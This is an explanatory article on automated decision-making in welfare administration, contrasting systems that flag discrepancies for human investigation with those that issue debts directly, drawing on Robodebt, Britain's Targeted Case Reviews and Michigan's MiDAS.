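# Removing human review from automated decisions in public services

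## The difference between flagging a case and deciding it

Public agencies that pay benefits and pensions run millions of data matches to find people they may have overpaid or who may no longer qualify. A data match compares two records about the same person, such as the agency's own record and one held by a tax office, employer, bank or local council. A difference between the two records is called a discrepancy, and it may or may not reflect a wrong payment.

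An agency can design its process to handle a discrepancy in one of two ways. In the first, the computer system flags the case as worth a look, and an official gathers and weighs evidence before the agency takes or withholds any money. In the second, the system goes straight from the discrepancy to a decision, an official act that changes what a person receives or owes, or records them as having committed fraud.

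### One discrepancy, two designs

Ruth Mercer, an invented claimant, works in a school kitchen and receives a benefit that falls by 50p for every pound she earns in a month. She reported earnings of £800 for March, which her employer had paid as £200 and later £600. The tax record for March shows £1,400 because the employer's payroll software filed the £600 payment twice. If the record were right, the agency would have overpaid her by £300.

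Under the flag design, Ruth's name goes on a list. An official opens the file, notices two identical entries, asks Ruth for her March payslips and closes the case. Under the other design, a program halves the £600 difference, records a £300 debt against her and posts a demand for payment. If she does nothing, the agency takes the money out of her next benefit payments. To clear the debt, she has to show that a payment never reached her, possibly years after the month it was recorded for, and her employer holds the payroll records that would settle it.

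Removing the investigator therefore shifts the burden of proof from the agency to Ruth. She has to produce evidence that she owes nothing, when the agency would otherwise have had to show that she owes something.

If Ruth had really earned £1,400, both designs would have arrived at the same £300, and the automated one would have done so faster and more cheaply. But an agency also has to establish why an overpayment happened. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, sorts overpayments by cause. The National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, describes the categories in its *Report on Accounts* (2026). Fraud means that the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information and officials suspect intent (an estimated £6.8 billion in 2025-26). Claimant error is the same failure without the intent (£2.0 billion). Official error is the government's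 own mistake or delay (£1.1 billion). Even if a match gets Ruth's £300 right, it doesn't show whether she lied, misread the form, or sent in a payslip that a clerk forgot to enter.

Even people who look at the files disagree about who is at fault. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018-19 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits when DWP's own records show those benefits.

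Some laws also give the official discretion to judge circumstances such as intent, hardship or a reasonable excuse. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian agencies, describes how to recognise discretion in a statute: the text offers a range of options, uses the word "may", or sets a broad standard such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". The decision-maker then has to establish the facts and also decide how much weight each one deserves, and a pair of earnings figures doesn't help with that weighing.

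### The chain of steps

Both designs follow one sequence, from the comparison of records to the point where the person contests the result.

| Step | What happens | Flag design | Fully automated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | A program compares two records | Program | Program |
| Discrepancy | The program finds a difference | Program | Program |
| Selection | The agency picks the cases to pursue | Program, official or both | Program |
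| Investigation | An official gathers and weighs evidence | Official | Missing |
| Decision | The agency settles what the person owes or receives | Official | Program |
| Notice | The agency tells the person | Either | Program |
| Recovery | The agency collects the money | Either | Program, at least at the start |
| Appeal | The person contests the decision | Official or tribunal | Official or tribunal |

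Selection deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an agency can easily drop a case at that stage. The Cabinet Office's *Draft Code of Data Matching Practice* lets each British public body decide whether to investigate a match further or take no action. A fully automated system replaces that judgment with a threshold, such as pursuing every gap above £50, then skips the investigation and decides the case automatically.

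People can appeal under both designs, but an appeal in the flag design is a second look at the case, while in the automated design it is the first time any person examines the evidence, and it happens only for people who ask. Britain already makes some decisions the second way. In a written answer of February 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister confirmed that DWP uses automated decision-making in some areas and tells customers how to request a human review afterwards.

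### What the output is allowed to do

A system that flags cases and one that decides them can use the same matching code. In Ruth's case the program produces a row of data with a name, a month, two earnings figures and the gap between them. That row is a flag if it goes into a caseworker's queue, and a decision if it goes to the debt ledger and the letter printer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman makes a similar point when it lists the jobs an automated system may do, from supplying matched data for fact-finding, to recommending a decision to an official, to making the decision itself. An outsider therefore can't learn which design an agency runs from a technical description of the software, and has to find out where the output goes.

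The National Fraud Initiative, a British programme that matches payroll, pension and benefit records across councils, police authorities, health bodies and others, is designed to flag cases rather than decide them. According to the Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice*, the matching is automatic and involves no decisions. A match may indicate an inconsistency, but nobody can assume fraud, error or any other explanation until a person has investigated. Audit Scotland's *Draft code of data matching practice* (2026) similarly refers to patterns that "may indicate fraud and need to be investigated". These are rules for the bodies that receive the lists of matches, and are weaker evidence of how each body handles its list when staff are busy.

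A single process can also treat its outputs differently depending on whom they would harm. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a member of staff, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The record also mentions requests that are "approved automatically". Elsewhere it says that humans make all payment decisions, which seems to contradict this unless it means only decisions on requests sent to staff. On the most natural reading, the system can approve an advance without human review, but only a member of staff can decline one.

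The term "automated decision-making" has more than one meaning. Counsel's article for barristers, *Good decision making*, applies it to processes with or without human input. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Australian welfare lawyer Terry Carney (2026) uses it only for systems that effectively replace a human decision, not those that merely aid one. The term "fully automated decision" avoids this ambiguity because it means a decision that a system issues without a person first examining the individual case.

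### How often a flag is right

Ruth's case is a false positive, a flag or decision against someone who did nothing wrong or owes nothing. Precision is the share of flags, or of adverse decisions, that turn out to be right.

In DWP's Targeted Case Review, staff go through Universal Credit claims that may be incorrect. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, against the 24% DWP had expected. When an investigator checks the claim, a review that finds nothing to correct takes up staff time and causes the claimant some worry and paperwork. If a program turned every such flag into a debt, about four debts in five would be wrong. This is an illustration and not a forecast, since these reviews pick out claims that look risky in general. A match on one specific earnings figure might be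 much more accurate, or less, and an agency that doesn't investigate has no easy way of knowing.

Such an agency does have a reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that are overturned, but this is a poor substitute for an error rate. Suppose a system issues 1,000 debts and 400 are wrong, an error rate of 40%. Sixty people appeal and 45 of them win. The reversal rate is 75%, higher than the error rate because people with good evidence are more likely to appeal. A press officer could also divide 45 by 1,000 and announce that 4.5% of debts were mistaken, which is far too low. A reversal rate equals the error rate only if someone re-examines every decision and gets each one right.

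Sampling gets closer to measuring whether decisions are correct. DWP's *Background information and methodology note* explains that the department reviews a statistically representative sample of claims for its annual estimates and checks whether each person received the correct amount. The note adds that the result is not a measure of proven fraud. An agency could do the same with automated debts, but it would need investigators.

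The advances model has a version of this check built in. Staff receive a mix of high-risk and randomly chosen requests, without a risk rating and without being told that a model sent them. Because staff don't know which requests are which, their findings allow a fair comparison of the two groups. On that basis, DWP reports that the model was around three times as effective as random selection in 2024-25.

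### Suspensions and signatures

Two common arrangements fall between flagging a case and deciding it. One is automatic suspension, in which a flag stops the payment before anyone has investigated. Formally, Ruth has no debt and no finding against her, and an official will eventually review her file, but in the meantime she can't pay her rent. The agency has kept its investigator, but the harm now happens before the investigation.

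In nominal review, a person signs off the system's decision but lacks the time, information or power to change it. If one official has to approve 600 proposed debts in an eight-hour day, each gets 48 seconds, which is enough to read a name and click. An organisation chart would show this as the flag design, but for Ruth it is hard to tell apart from the automated one.

### Why agencies take the investigator out

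Once a matching program exists, running another comparison and sending another letter cost almost nothing. Nearly all of the cost of an extra case comes from the official who reviews the match before the letter goes out. Carney names efficiency and restraint on public spending as a key driver of automation in government. The Commonwealth Ombudsman adds consistency, which is a real benefit because a fixed formula won't treat the same payslip differently, as two tired officials might.

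In Britain, around 6,000 people were working on Targeted Case Review by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The programme had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £500 per claim reviewed.

Backlogs add to the pressure because matches arrive in batches and officials work at a steady pace. Ten investigators who each close four cases a day would need 500 working days, or about two years, to clear 20,000 flags. The National Fraud Initiative runs its main exercise every two years, so the next list would arrive as they finished.

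DWP also has savings targets. It first expected Targeted Case Review to save £2 billion by 2026-27 and now expects £13.6 billion by March 2030. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026) commits the government to £14.6 billion of savings by the end of 2030-31 from this and other checks. DWP also wants to cut overpayments to 2.8% of welfare spending by 2028-29, from 3.2% in 2025-26 on the same measure. These targets don't require removing officials, and DWP has so far responded by hiring reviewers. But DWP can meet a savings target even if its flags are less accurate than planned. Targeted Case Review beat its savings expectation by 11% even though it missed its expectation for the share of incorrect claims.

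### Fixed rules and machine learning

Most systems that issue debts or stop payments are much simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests. In a fixed-rule system, people write the rule and the computer applies it. For example, the computer might subtract reported earnings from taxed earnings and flag the case if the gap exceeds £50. Anyone with the rule and the two figures can check the result by hand. If the rule rests on a false assumption, it produces the same error for everyone in the same position.

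A machine-learning model learns which combinations of features went with fraud from old claims labelled with their outcomes, then estimates the probability that a new claim is fraudulent. Staff set a threshold above which a claim gets a review. Such a model can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, and the Cabinet Office concedes that static rules are not always enough to catch complex fraud. But the score is based on how closely a claimant resembles earlier ones, which is weaker evidence than a discrepancy in the claimant's own records, and it is harder to explain.

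Morgan Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, used 51 freedom of information requests to study DWP's methods. They found that the department uses both data matching and risk-scoring models, and that claims flagged by either go to at least one human caseworker. In 2025 the National Audit Office counted one machine-learning model in use and four in development or testing. DWP is now testing a model to select claims for Targeted Case Review, with staff still making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

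A system's sophistication has little bearing on whether it flags cases or decides them. The advances model uses machine learning, and over three years it led to about 7,000 refusals. DWP told Parliament that a member of staff reviewed each of these requests before refusing it. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, used fixed rules, but they issued debts and fraud findings to people whose cases no official had examined.

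## What an investigator adds to a data match

Centrelink was the arm of Australia's Department of Human Services that paid pensions, unemployment benefit and student allowances. Until the middle of 2015, its officials investigated a small share of its data matches and left the rest alone. The Robodebt scheme later automated most of the officials' work but kept the same matching, so the older process shows what the officials had contributed. The fullest account of that process is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017).

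### From six million matches to 20,000 investigations

Each year Centrelink compiled a file of the names, dates of birth and past addresses of everyone who had received income support. The Australian Taxation Office searched for the same people in its own records and sent back the earnings that they and their employers had reported. The file held about 80 million identities, more than three times the country's population, presumably because one person can appear under several names and addresses. The tax office returned about six million matches.

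Programs then cleaned the data and discarded trivial differences, such as an employer's name that lacked "Pty Ltd" in one record. Other rules selected likely overpayments using factors such as the size of the earnings gap and how long the person had been on benefits that year. They ignored gaps below a minimum figure, which the Ombudsman knows but declined to publish. These were all fixed rules, not machine learning, and they left roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year.

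A risk matrix ranked the 300,000 data matches by how likely each was to end in a debt, and compliance officers investigated the top 20,000 or so. Centrelink did not pursue the rest because investigating them by hand would have cost too much.

An officer who took on a case checked the file and, if an overpayment looked possible, sent the person a legal notice demanding payslips or other proof of income. A current claimant who ignored the notice could lose their benefit. A former claimant risked up to 12 months in prison, unless they were unable to comply or had a reasonable excuse. If the payslips didn't arrive or were incomplete, the officer used a separate legal power to get payroll records from the employer. If the employer had no records, the officer could try other third parties.

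The officer needed a figure for each fortnight because Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in it, while the tax record usually held one total for the year. Centrelink's guidelines allowed income averaging, which spreads the yearly total evenly across the fortnights, but only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". They included a warning that the result could be wrong for anyone who had worked only part of the year or whose pay had varied. The officer typed the fortnightly earnings into a debt calculator, and if it showed an overpayment, Centrelink sent the demand.

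### What an officer could find out

An investigator can resolve some discrepancies with a quick check. A claimant might declare wages from "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's, while the tax record uses the company's formal name. A program could count that as a second, undeclared job, but an officer could search the business register or ring the claimant and find that there is only one.

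Employment dates caused similar problems. The Ombudsman gives the example of a student who works two weeks each holiday for an employer that reports a single job running from her first day to her last. Her record therefore shows earnings in months when she earned nothing. An officer who speaks to her learns about the gaps.

Mistaken identity was a much smaller problem. The Ombudsman puts the number of mismatched people at about 20 a year, though that presumably covers only known cases. On those figures, nearly all false positives involved the right person but a wrong or incomplete fact about them.

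Officers could also get evidence that neither database held, such as an employer's payroll records. A claimant could ask for these too, but had no legal power to make the employer answer. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff, mentions former employers who might refuse to help or whom nobody could reach any longer. Much of an officer's value therefore lay in the legal power to demand records. Centrelink's officers stopped asking employers for records in July 2015, a year before the automated system started. They still worked on the cases, but whenever a claimant didn't reply, they averaged the tax figure instead.

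A discrepancy also doesn't show who is to blame. Australian law added 10% to a debt if the person had refused or failed to give information about their income, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information, unless they had a reasonable excuse. An officer might learn that someone was in hospital when the notice arrived, which a comparison of earnings wouldn't reveal. It is unclear how often officers used this discretion. According to the Ombudsman, the department had until recently added the 10% automatically, unless the person belonged to an exempt group or gave personal reasons for not declaring their income accurately.

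Officers dropped many of the cases they opened. Official figures from a closely related matching programme show that 17% of discrepancies went no further after contact with the claimant in 2007, and 25.5% in 2010. The Ombudsman objected when people later quoted a similar figure, about 20%, as Robodebt's error rate. Officers drop a case before anyone has decided that the person owes anything, so a dropped case isn't an error. But the share of cases dropped gives a rough minimum for the share of demands that would have been wrong if Centrelink had sent them based on the discrepancy alone.

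Someone who reviews many similar files can also notice that they keep going wrong for the same reason. In Britain, reviewers of Universal Credit claims found that people often failed to report changes in their circumstances. The National Audit Office reports that DWP responded by planning periodic redeclarations, in which claimants confirm their details again. Similarly, an official who saw ten duplicated payments from one employer could spot the payroll fault in Ruth's case and fix it for her colleagues too.

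The shortage of officers also protected people, though nobody seems to have planned it. With 20,000 investigations a year, Centrelink could wrongly pursue at most 20,000 people a year. Under Robodebt, it planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016-17.

### The arithmetic of checking

An investigator changes the error rate by confirming most of the real overpayments and few of the false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much:

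posterior odds = prior odds × (share of true cases confirmed ÷ share of false cases confirmed)

The prior odds are the ratio of real to false overpayments among the matches before anyone reviews them. The posterior odds are the same ratio among the debts the agency then issues.

In an invented example, a program produces 100,000 matches, of which 60,000 are real overpayments. The prior odds that a match is a real overpayment are 60,000 to 40,000, or 1.5. If the agency sends a debt notice to everyone matched, 40,000 of its decisions, or 40%, are wrong.

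Now suppose investigators review every match and confirm 95% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones. Dividing 95 by 10 gives 9.5, and multiplying that by the prior odds of 1.5 gives posterior odds of 14.25. The agency issues 57,000 correct debts and 4,000 wrong ones, so 6.6% of its 61,000 debts are wrong. Its investigators also wrongly dismiss 3,000 real overpayments.

A reviewer who signs nearly everything might confirm 98% of the true cases and 90% of the false ones. Heavy caseloads and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, can produce rates like these. The ratio between the two rates is about 1.09, so a reviewer's confirmation barely changes the odds that a debt is real. The agency pays staff to review 100,000 cases and issues 94,800 debts, of which 36,000 (38%) are wrong. That error rate is two percentage points lower than it would be without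 review.

The two shares matter only in relation to each other. A reviewer who rejected half of cases by tossing a coin would look much stricter than the one who approves nearly everything, but 40% of the remaining debts would still be wrong. Tossing a coin would halve the number of people wronged, from 40,000 to 20,000, only because the agency would issue half as many debts.

In real agencies, staffing limits produce this second effect. If the investigators in the example have time for only 20,000 of the 100,000 matches, picked at random, they see 12,000 real overpayments and 8,000 false ones. They issue 11,400 correct debts and 800 wrong ones. The error rate is still 6.6%, but there are fifty times fewer wrong debts than the 40,000 that direct issue would have produced. The investigators' judgment reduces the number tenfold, and the limit on their time reduces it a further fivefold.

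The limit is expensive, though. This agency fails to collect 48,600 of the 60,000 real overpayments, nearly all because nobody opened the file. The average debt in a 2015 Centrelink pilot was A$2,546. At that average, the uncollected money comes to about A$124 million, which a finance ministry would be right to care about. Issuing every debt automatically would let the agency pursue that money, but the agency would also be demanding about A$102 million from people who owe nothing.

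The 95% and 10% figures are invented, and an agency would struggle to measure the real ones because someone would have to re-examine cases that officers had already confirmed or closed. The formula also treats every debt as either right or wrong, but a real debt can be for the wrong amount. By the time of the report on Centrelink's pilot, officials had finished eight appeals. They changed the debt in five and set it aside in two, mostly over slight miscalculations.

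### What happens when an agency goes further down the list

An agency that ranks its matches by risk first investigates those most likely to be real overpayments. Each time it extends the system, it reaches less likely cases, so the prior odds fall. The table below changes only the quality of the matches and keeps the same hypothetical investigator and nominal reviewer.

| Share of matches that are real overpayments | Wrong decisions if issued directly | Wrong decisions after investigation | Wrong decisions after nominal review |
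|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.6% | 18.7% |
| 60% | 40% | 6.6% | 38.0% |
| 30% | 70% | 19.7% | 68.2% |

In the bottom row, even a careful investigator gets almost one decision in five wrong. The investigator still misses 10% of false cases, but there are far more of them. An agency that has measured its accuracy on high-risk cases can't assume it will be as accurate on the rest.

Centrelink had investigated the riskiest 20,000 cases on its list each year. It took the next 100,000 from July 2015, then released all the remaining files into the automated system from July 2016. The Ombudsman thought the last group might contain a greater proportion of discrepancies that would not turn out to be debts. It criticised the project's managers for failing to see why this mattered when they relied on experience with the earlier cases.

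By the same reasoning, the 20,000 cap probably protected more people than the invented example suggests, because Centrelink's officers didn't pick their cases at random. If 80% of the cases at the top of the list were real, the investigators in the example would wrong 400 people, half as many as with random selection.

### When one rule makes every mistake

Suppose Ruth's employer runs school kitchens across the country and 3,000 of its staff receive the same benefit. In March its payroll software files one payment twice for each of them. A program with no check for duplicates sends out 3,000 false debt notices on the same day.

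Officials would get some of these cases wrong too, but not all in the same way. One might be tired and miss the repeated entry, while another might notice it in the first file and warn the office. The program applies the same rule from the first case to the last, because processing cases doesn't change the rule.

An average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed. Two agencies may each get 4% of decisions wrong, but one agency's errors may be scattered across all sorts of claimants while the other's all fall on people with irregular hours. Appeals are a slow way to discover the second kind of failure. If the same error affects 3,000 kitchen workers, each worker sees only her own letter, and a tribunal that cancels one debt may have no reason to suspect the other 2,999.

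One advantage of identical errors is that an agency can fix them together. Once somebody finds the duplicated payments, a search will list every affected worker, and the agency can cancel all the debts in an afternoon. Scattered human mistakes take much longer to trace.

Officials can also make identical mistakes if they all follow the same bad instruction. In 2015, Centrelink's officers averaged earnings by hand, using the same method that the automated system would use a year later. Officials protect people from a faulty rule only if they are allowed to depart from it and have a way to tell whoever can change it.

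### How often flags turn out to be right

Published figures on precision vary widely, partly because agencies count different things as a confirmed flag.

| Flags | Share confirmed | What counted as confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Australian discrepancies, 2007 | 83% | Case continued after contact with the claimant |
| Australian discrepancies, 2010 | 74.5% | Case continued after contact with the claimant |
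| Centrelink pilot, 2015, all cases | 69.6% | Officials raised a debt |
| Centrelink pilot, 2015, targeted risk categories | 76.8% | Officials raised a debt |
| British Targeted Case Reviews, 2022-23 | 32% | Reviewer found the claim incorrect |
| British Targeted Case Reviews, 2023-24 | 24% | Reviewer found the claim incorrect |
| British Targeted Case Reviews, 2024-25 | 20% | Reviewer found the claim incorrect |

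The Australian figures look much better than the British ones, and some of the gap is probably real. Centrelink flagged specific differences in earnings, above a minimum size, for a year that had already ended. British reviewers receive claims that seem risky in general, with no particular sum in dispute.

But the Australian figures also overstate how accurate the flags were. Of the 2,600 people in the pilot, only 40% contacted Centrelink after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures. Staff had spread those figures over the period of employment, so some of the debts behind the 69.6% rested on averaged income that no payslip had confirmed. A figure for debts raised is therefore an upper limit on precision unless somebody has checked the debts.

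### Targeted Case Reviews in Britain

DWP set up Targeted Case Reviews in 2022. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, Stevens's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, traces them to the pandemic, when the department relaxed its checks on new claims and later re-examined 900,000 awards.

Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, describe how reviews worked early in the programme. A risk-based system assessed all Universal Credit claims more than six months old and suggested which to review. DWP told the claimant about the review and asked for evidence that the claim was genuine and correct. An interview followed by phone or in person, usually lasting around 90 minutes. If the claimant didn't engage, DWP suspended the benefit. If the review found an overpayment, DWP corrected the claim and could recover the money from future payments. The selection method was "not,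 at present, very clear", even to specialists in administrative law.

The most widely quoted figure for the programme's precision is that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors, which IBTimes UK attributes to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group. DWP's own *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600, also 21%, found something incorrect.

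Those 243,600 cases include claims on which DWP had been paying too little. The 21% is therefore a fair measure of how often a review finds a mistake, but the share of reviews that find a dishonest claimant must be lower. The figures also rely on what reviewers typed in by hand, though analysts check them periodically.

As the programme grew, the share of reviewed claims found to be incorrect fell from 32% in 2022-23 to 24% the next year and 20% in 2024-25. Staff completed 24,180, 202,130 and 923,630 reviews in those years. The fall would be expected if DWP had started with the riskiest claims and worked down, but other changes could also have contributed. DWP hired a contractor, TP, which had the equivalent of about 2,600 full-time staff doing reviews by January 2025, and new reviewers may miss errors that experienced ones would catch. Universal Credit claims were also becoming more accurate,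 with overpayments falling from 12.4% of spending in 2023-24 to 9.7% in 2024-25.

The National Audit Office's report compares the targeted reviews with the random testing behind DWP's annual estimates. *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* puts DWP's random sample at about 12,900 claims, with staff asking claimants for documents such as tenancy agreements. In 2024-25 this random testing found 24% of cases incorrect, while the targeted reviews found 20%. Taken at face value, these figures mean DWP would have found errors more often by selecting claims at random.

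DWP told the auditors that the two exercises have different aims and methods, which limits how far anyone can compare them. Random testing counts a claim as incorrect if the payment is out by as little as 10p, while the targeted reviews look for larger errors. The objection is reasonable, because targeting could find fewer errors than random selection and still find the expensive ones. But it doesn't show that the targeting works. To show that, DWP would have to review both groups equally thoroughly and count only errors above the same amount.

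When a flagged claim turns out to be correct, the claimant has still spent time on the review. In 2024-25, about 736,000 reviews found nothing to correct. If each involved a 90-minute interview, these claimants spent about 1.1 million hours on the phone or in an office, not counting the time spent finding documents.

The process does serious harm to some people. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports on a claimant whom DWP reviewed repeatedly, although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. One case can't show how common this is, but it does show that a flag can cause harm even when a human reviews it. An agency therefore has reason to improve how it selects people for review, even if every final decision is right.

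PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports that the government has extended the reviews to 2031 and will run similar reviews of Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, from 2026 to 2029. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 people who had gone through a review. The researchers expect millions more people to face one.

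### Choosing cases with machine learning

DWP's trial of a machine-learning model to choose claims for review became public in November 2026. The department's permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said the model would help officials set priorities. A spokesperson said that staff would always make the decisions and that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion.

This reply addresses who makes the decision, but not how accurate the flags are. A model that selects cases well raises the prior odds in the formula but does not change the second part, which depends on the investigator. Better selection would still be useful, because fewer people with correct claims would have to go through a review.

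A few weeks earlier, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. In its reply of 22 October, published on the UK Parliament's written questions and answers site, the department said it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures.

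Spencer was asking how often the models are right, and the narrow wording let DWP avoid the question. Its answer may still be literally true. DWP can treat a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether a claim is accurate, as something other than a fraud investigation, and the model for Universal Credit advances sends risky requests to a caseworker who isn't necessarily a fraud investigator.

The advances model is the best evidence so far of how such a system performs. DWP estimates that it saved £4.4 million between May 2022 and the auditors' report in October 2025. The model is three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud, but the share of honest people among those it flags also depends on how common fraud is. If 2% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 6% of the model's flags would be right and 94% would be wrong. If 20% were fraudulent, the model would be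 right 60% of the time.

The model was also less accurate for some groups than for others. DWP's analysis for 2024-25 found that the model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over for review, and too many who were not British nationals. Staff could still approve their requests, but these claimants had to wait for a person to review their case, while others didn't. DWP concluded that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model while trying to improve it.

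The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools also flagged disabled people disproportionately. The published analysis of the advances model can't settle that, because DWP had enough data to test only age out of the nine characteristics that equality law protects. A new model that learns from old cases could repeat their patterns unnoticed if DWP lacks the data to check for them.

DWP says it must keep some of the new model's selection criteria confidential so that fraudsters can't work around them. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, wants departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. DWP could be more open without revealing what triggers a flag by publishing how often the model's flags are right, overall and for each group.

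Banks will soon supply flags too. DWP has issued its first notice requiring them to identify accounts that suggest a claimant has undeclared savings or has stayed abroad too long. DWP accepts in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". For instance, part of a large balance might belong to a relative. The bank can report the balance, but an investigator has to find out whose money it is.

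Healey has said that DWP will consider alternatives if the new selection model doesn't perform as expected. DWP could test the model using the same blind comparison with random cases as in the advances system. This would show whether the model finds more errors than random selection does, and whether those errors are larger.

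## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: cases with and without an investigator

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS issued most of the fraud findings without anyone examining the case, and the rest went to an investigator. In 2016 and 2017, the agency reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed and published how many it reversed in each group.

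### Why Michigan automated its fraud findings

The agency was short of money after the 2008 recession. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that it may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, and that it had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years.

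The tender for a new system required it to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The wording appears in *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit that five claimants brought against agency officials and contractors.

A consulting firm, CSG, helped write the tender. It also urged managers to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought such findings were too harsh on claimants. CSG suggested that the program recommend decisions and examiners make them, but an examiner who disagreed with the program would have needed a manager's approval. The agency instead let MiDAS issue the findings itself.

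### From a discrepancy to a fraud finding

The most detailed account of how MiDAS worked comes from an earlier ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. Judge David Lawson called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", sets of fixed if-then rules supplied by the agency.

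A case usually began when the wages an employer had paid did not match the weeks for which the person had claimed benefits. An employer could also prompt one by objecting that the person had resigned. MiDAS then generated a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic correspondence received an email telling them to check their online account and had 10 days to answer, while those who had chosen paper had 14 days.

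Former claimants had little reason to open that account. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming in June 2013, and her questionnaire appeared there in May 2014. She later admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. MiDAS also processed cases from as far back as 2007, according to a Detroit Free Press investigation in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

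The logic trees classified anyone who missed the deadline as having knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. The older form had warned people of this and set out the facts behind the suspicion. The new form did neither, and offered multiple-choice answers that a program could process. Some of those answers led directly to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

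MiDAS had no rule for distinguishing a lie from a mistake, even though a fraud finding added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, with the higher rate for larger sums. Cahoo's alleged overpayment was $7,095, and her penalty was four times that, $28,380.

Some people who appeared not to have replied had done so. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a filing system that MiDAS couldn't read. Robert Kester had correctly reported that he had quit his job, but MiDAS issued a fraud finding anyway. At his hearing, the agency's representative conceded that there had been no fraud. Judges' decisions and internal records suggest that some data went missing when the agency moved from its old mainframe to MiDAS, though officials would neither confirm nor deny this.

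People had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and arranged to intercept tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from wages. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and notices went to her old address. Her cases went from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and the agency collected $5,983.71 from her. Mendyk accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake, which MiDAS had no way to check.

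An appeal could succeed, but it could be expensive. A man named Patterson used $2,000 he had set aside for his taxes to hire a lawyer, and the judge found no evidence that he had committed fraud (Michigan Public, 2015).

### Quarterly wages spread over weeks

Employers reported wages quarterly, but benefits depended on weekly earnings. When the agency lacked weekly figures, it used income averaging. CSG had recommended this for cases where the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible earnings information.

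Suppose a welder earns $1,200 a week for eight weeks, loses his job, and claims $362 a week in benefits for the remaining five weeks of the quarter. His employer correctly reports paying him $9,600. The agency averages this over the quarter's 13 weeks and counts him as earning about $738 a week, even in the five weeks when he earned nothing. It concludes that he hid a job while claiming benefits and must repay all $1,810. A 400% penalty brings the total to $9,050.

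The agency appears to have used this method in its notice to Khadija Cole, which listed her wages as $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency claimed an overpayment of $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the calculation without showing that the result was wrong. Judge Lawson described averaged income as "falsified evidence" in his later ruling.

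### What the state's review found

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results of its review in August 2017 (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*). The review covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
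|---|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Opened by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

43,928 cases, or 70%, were reversed, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from SBAM, a Michigan business association. One person could have more than one case.

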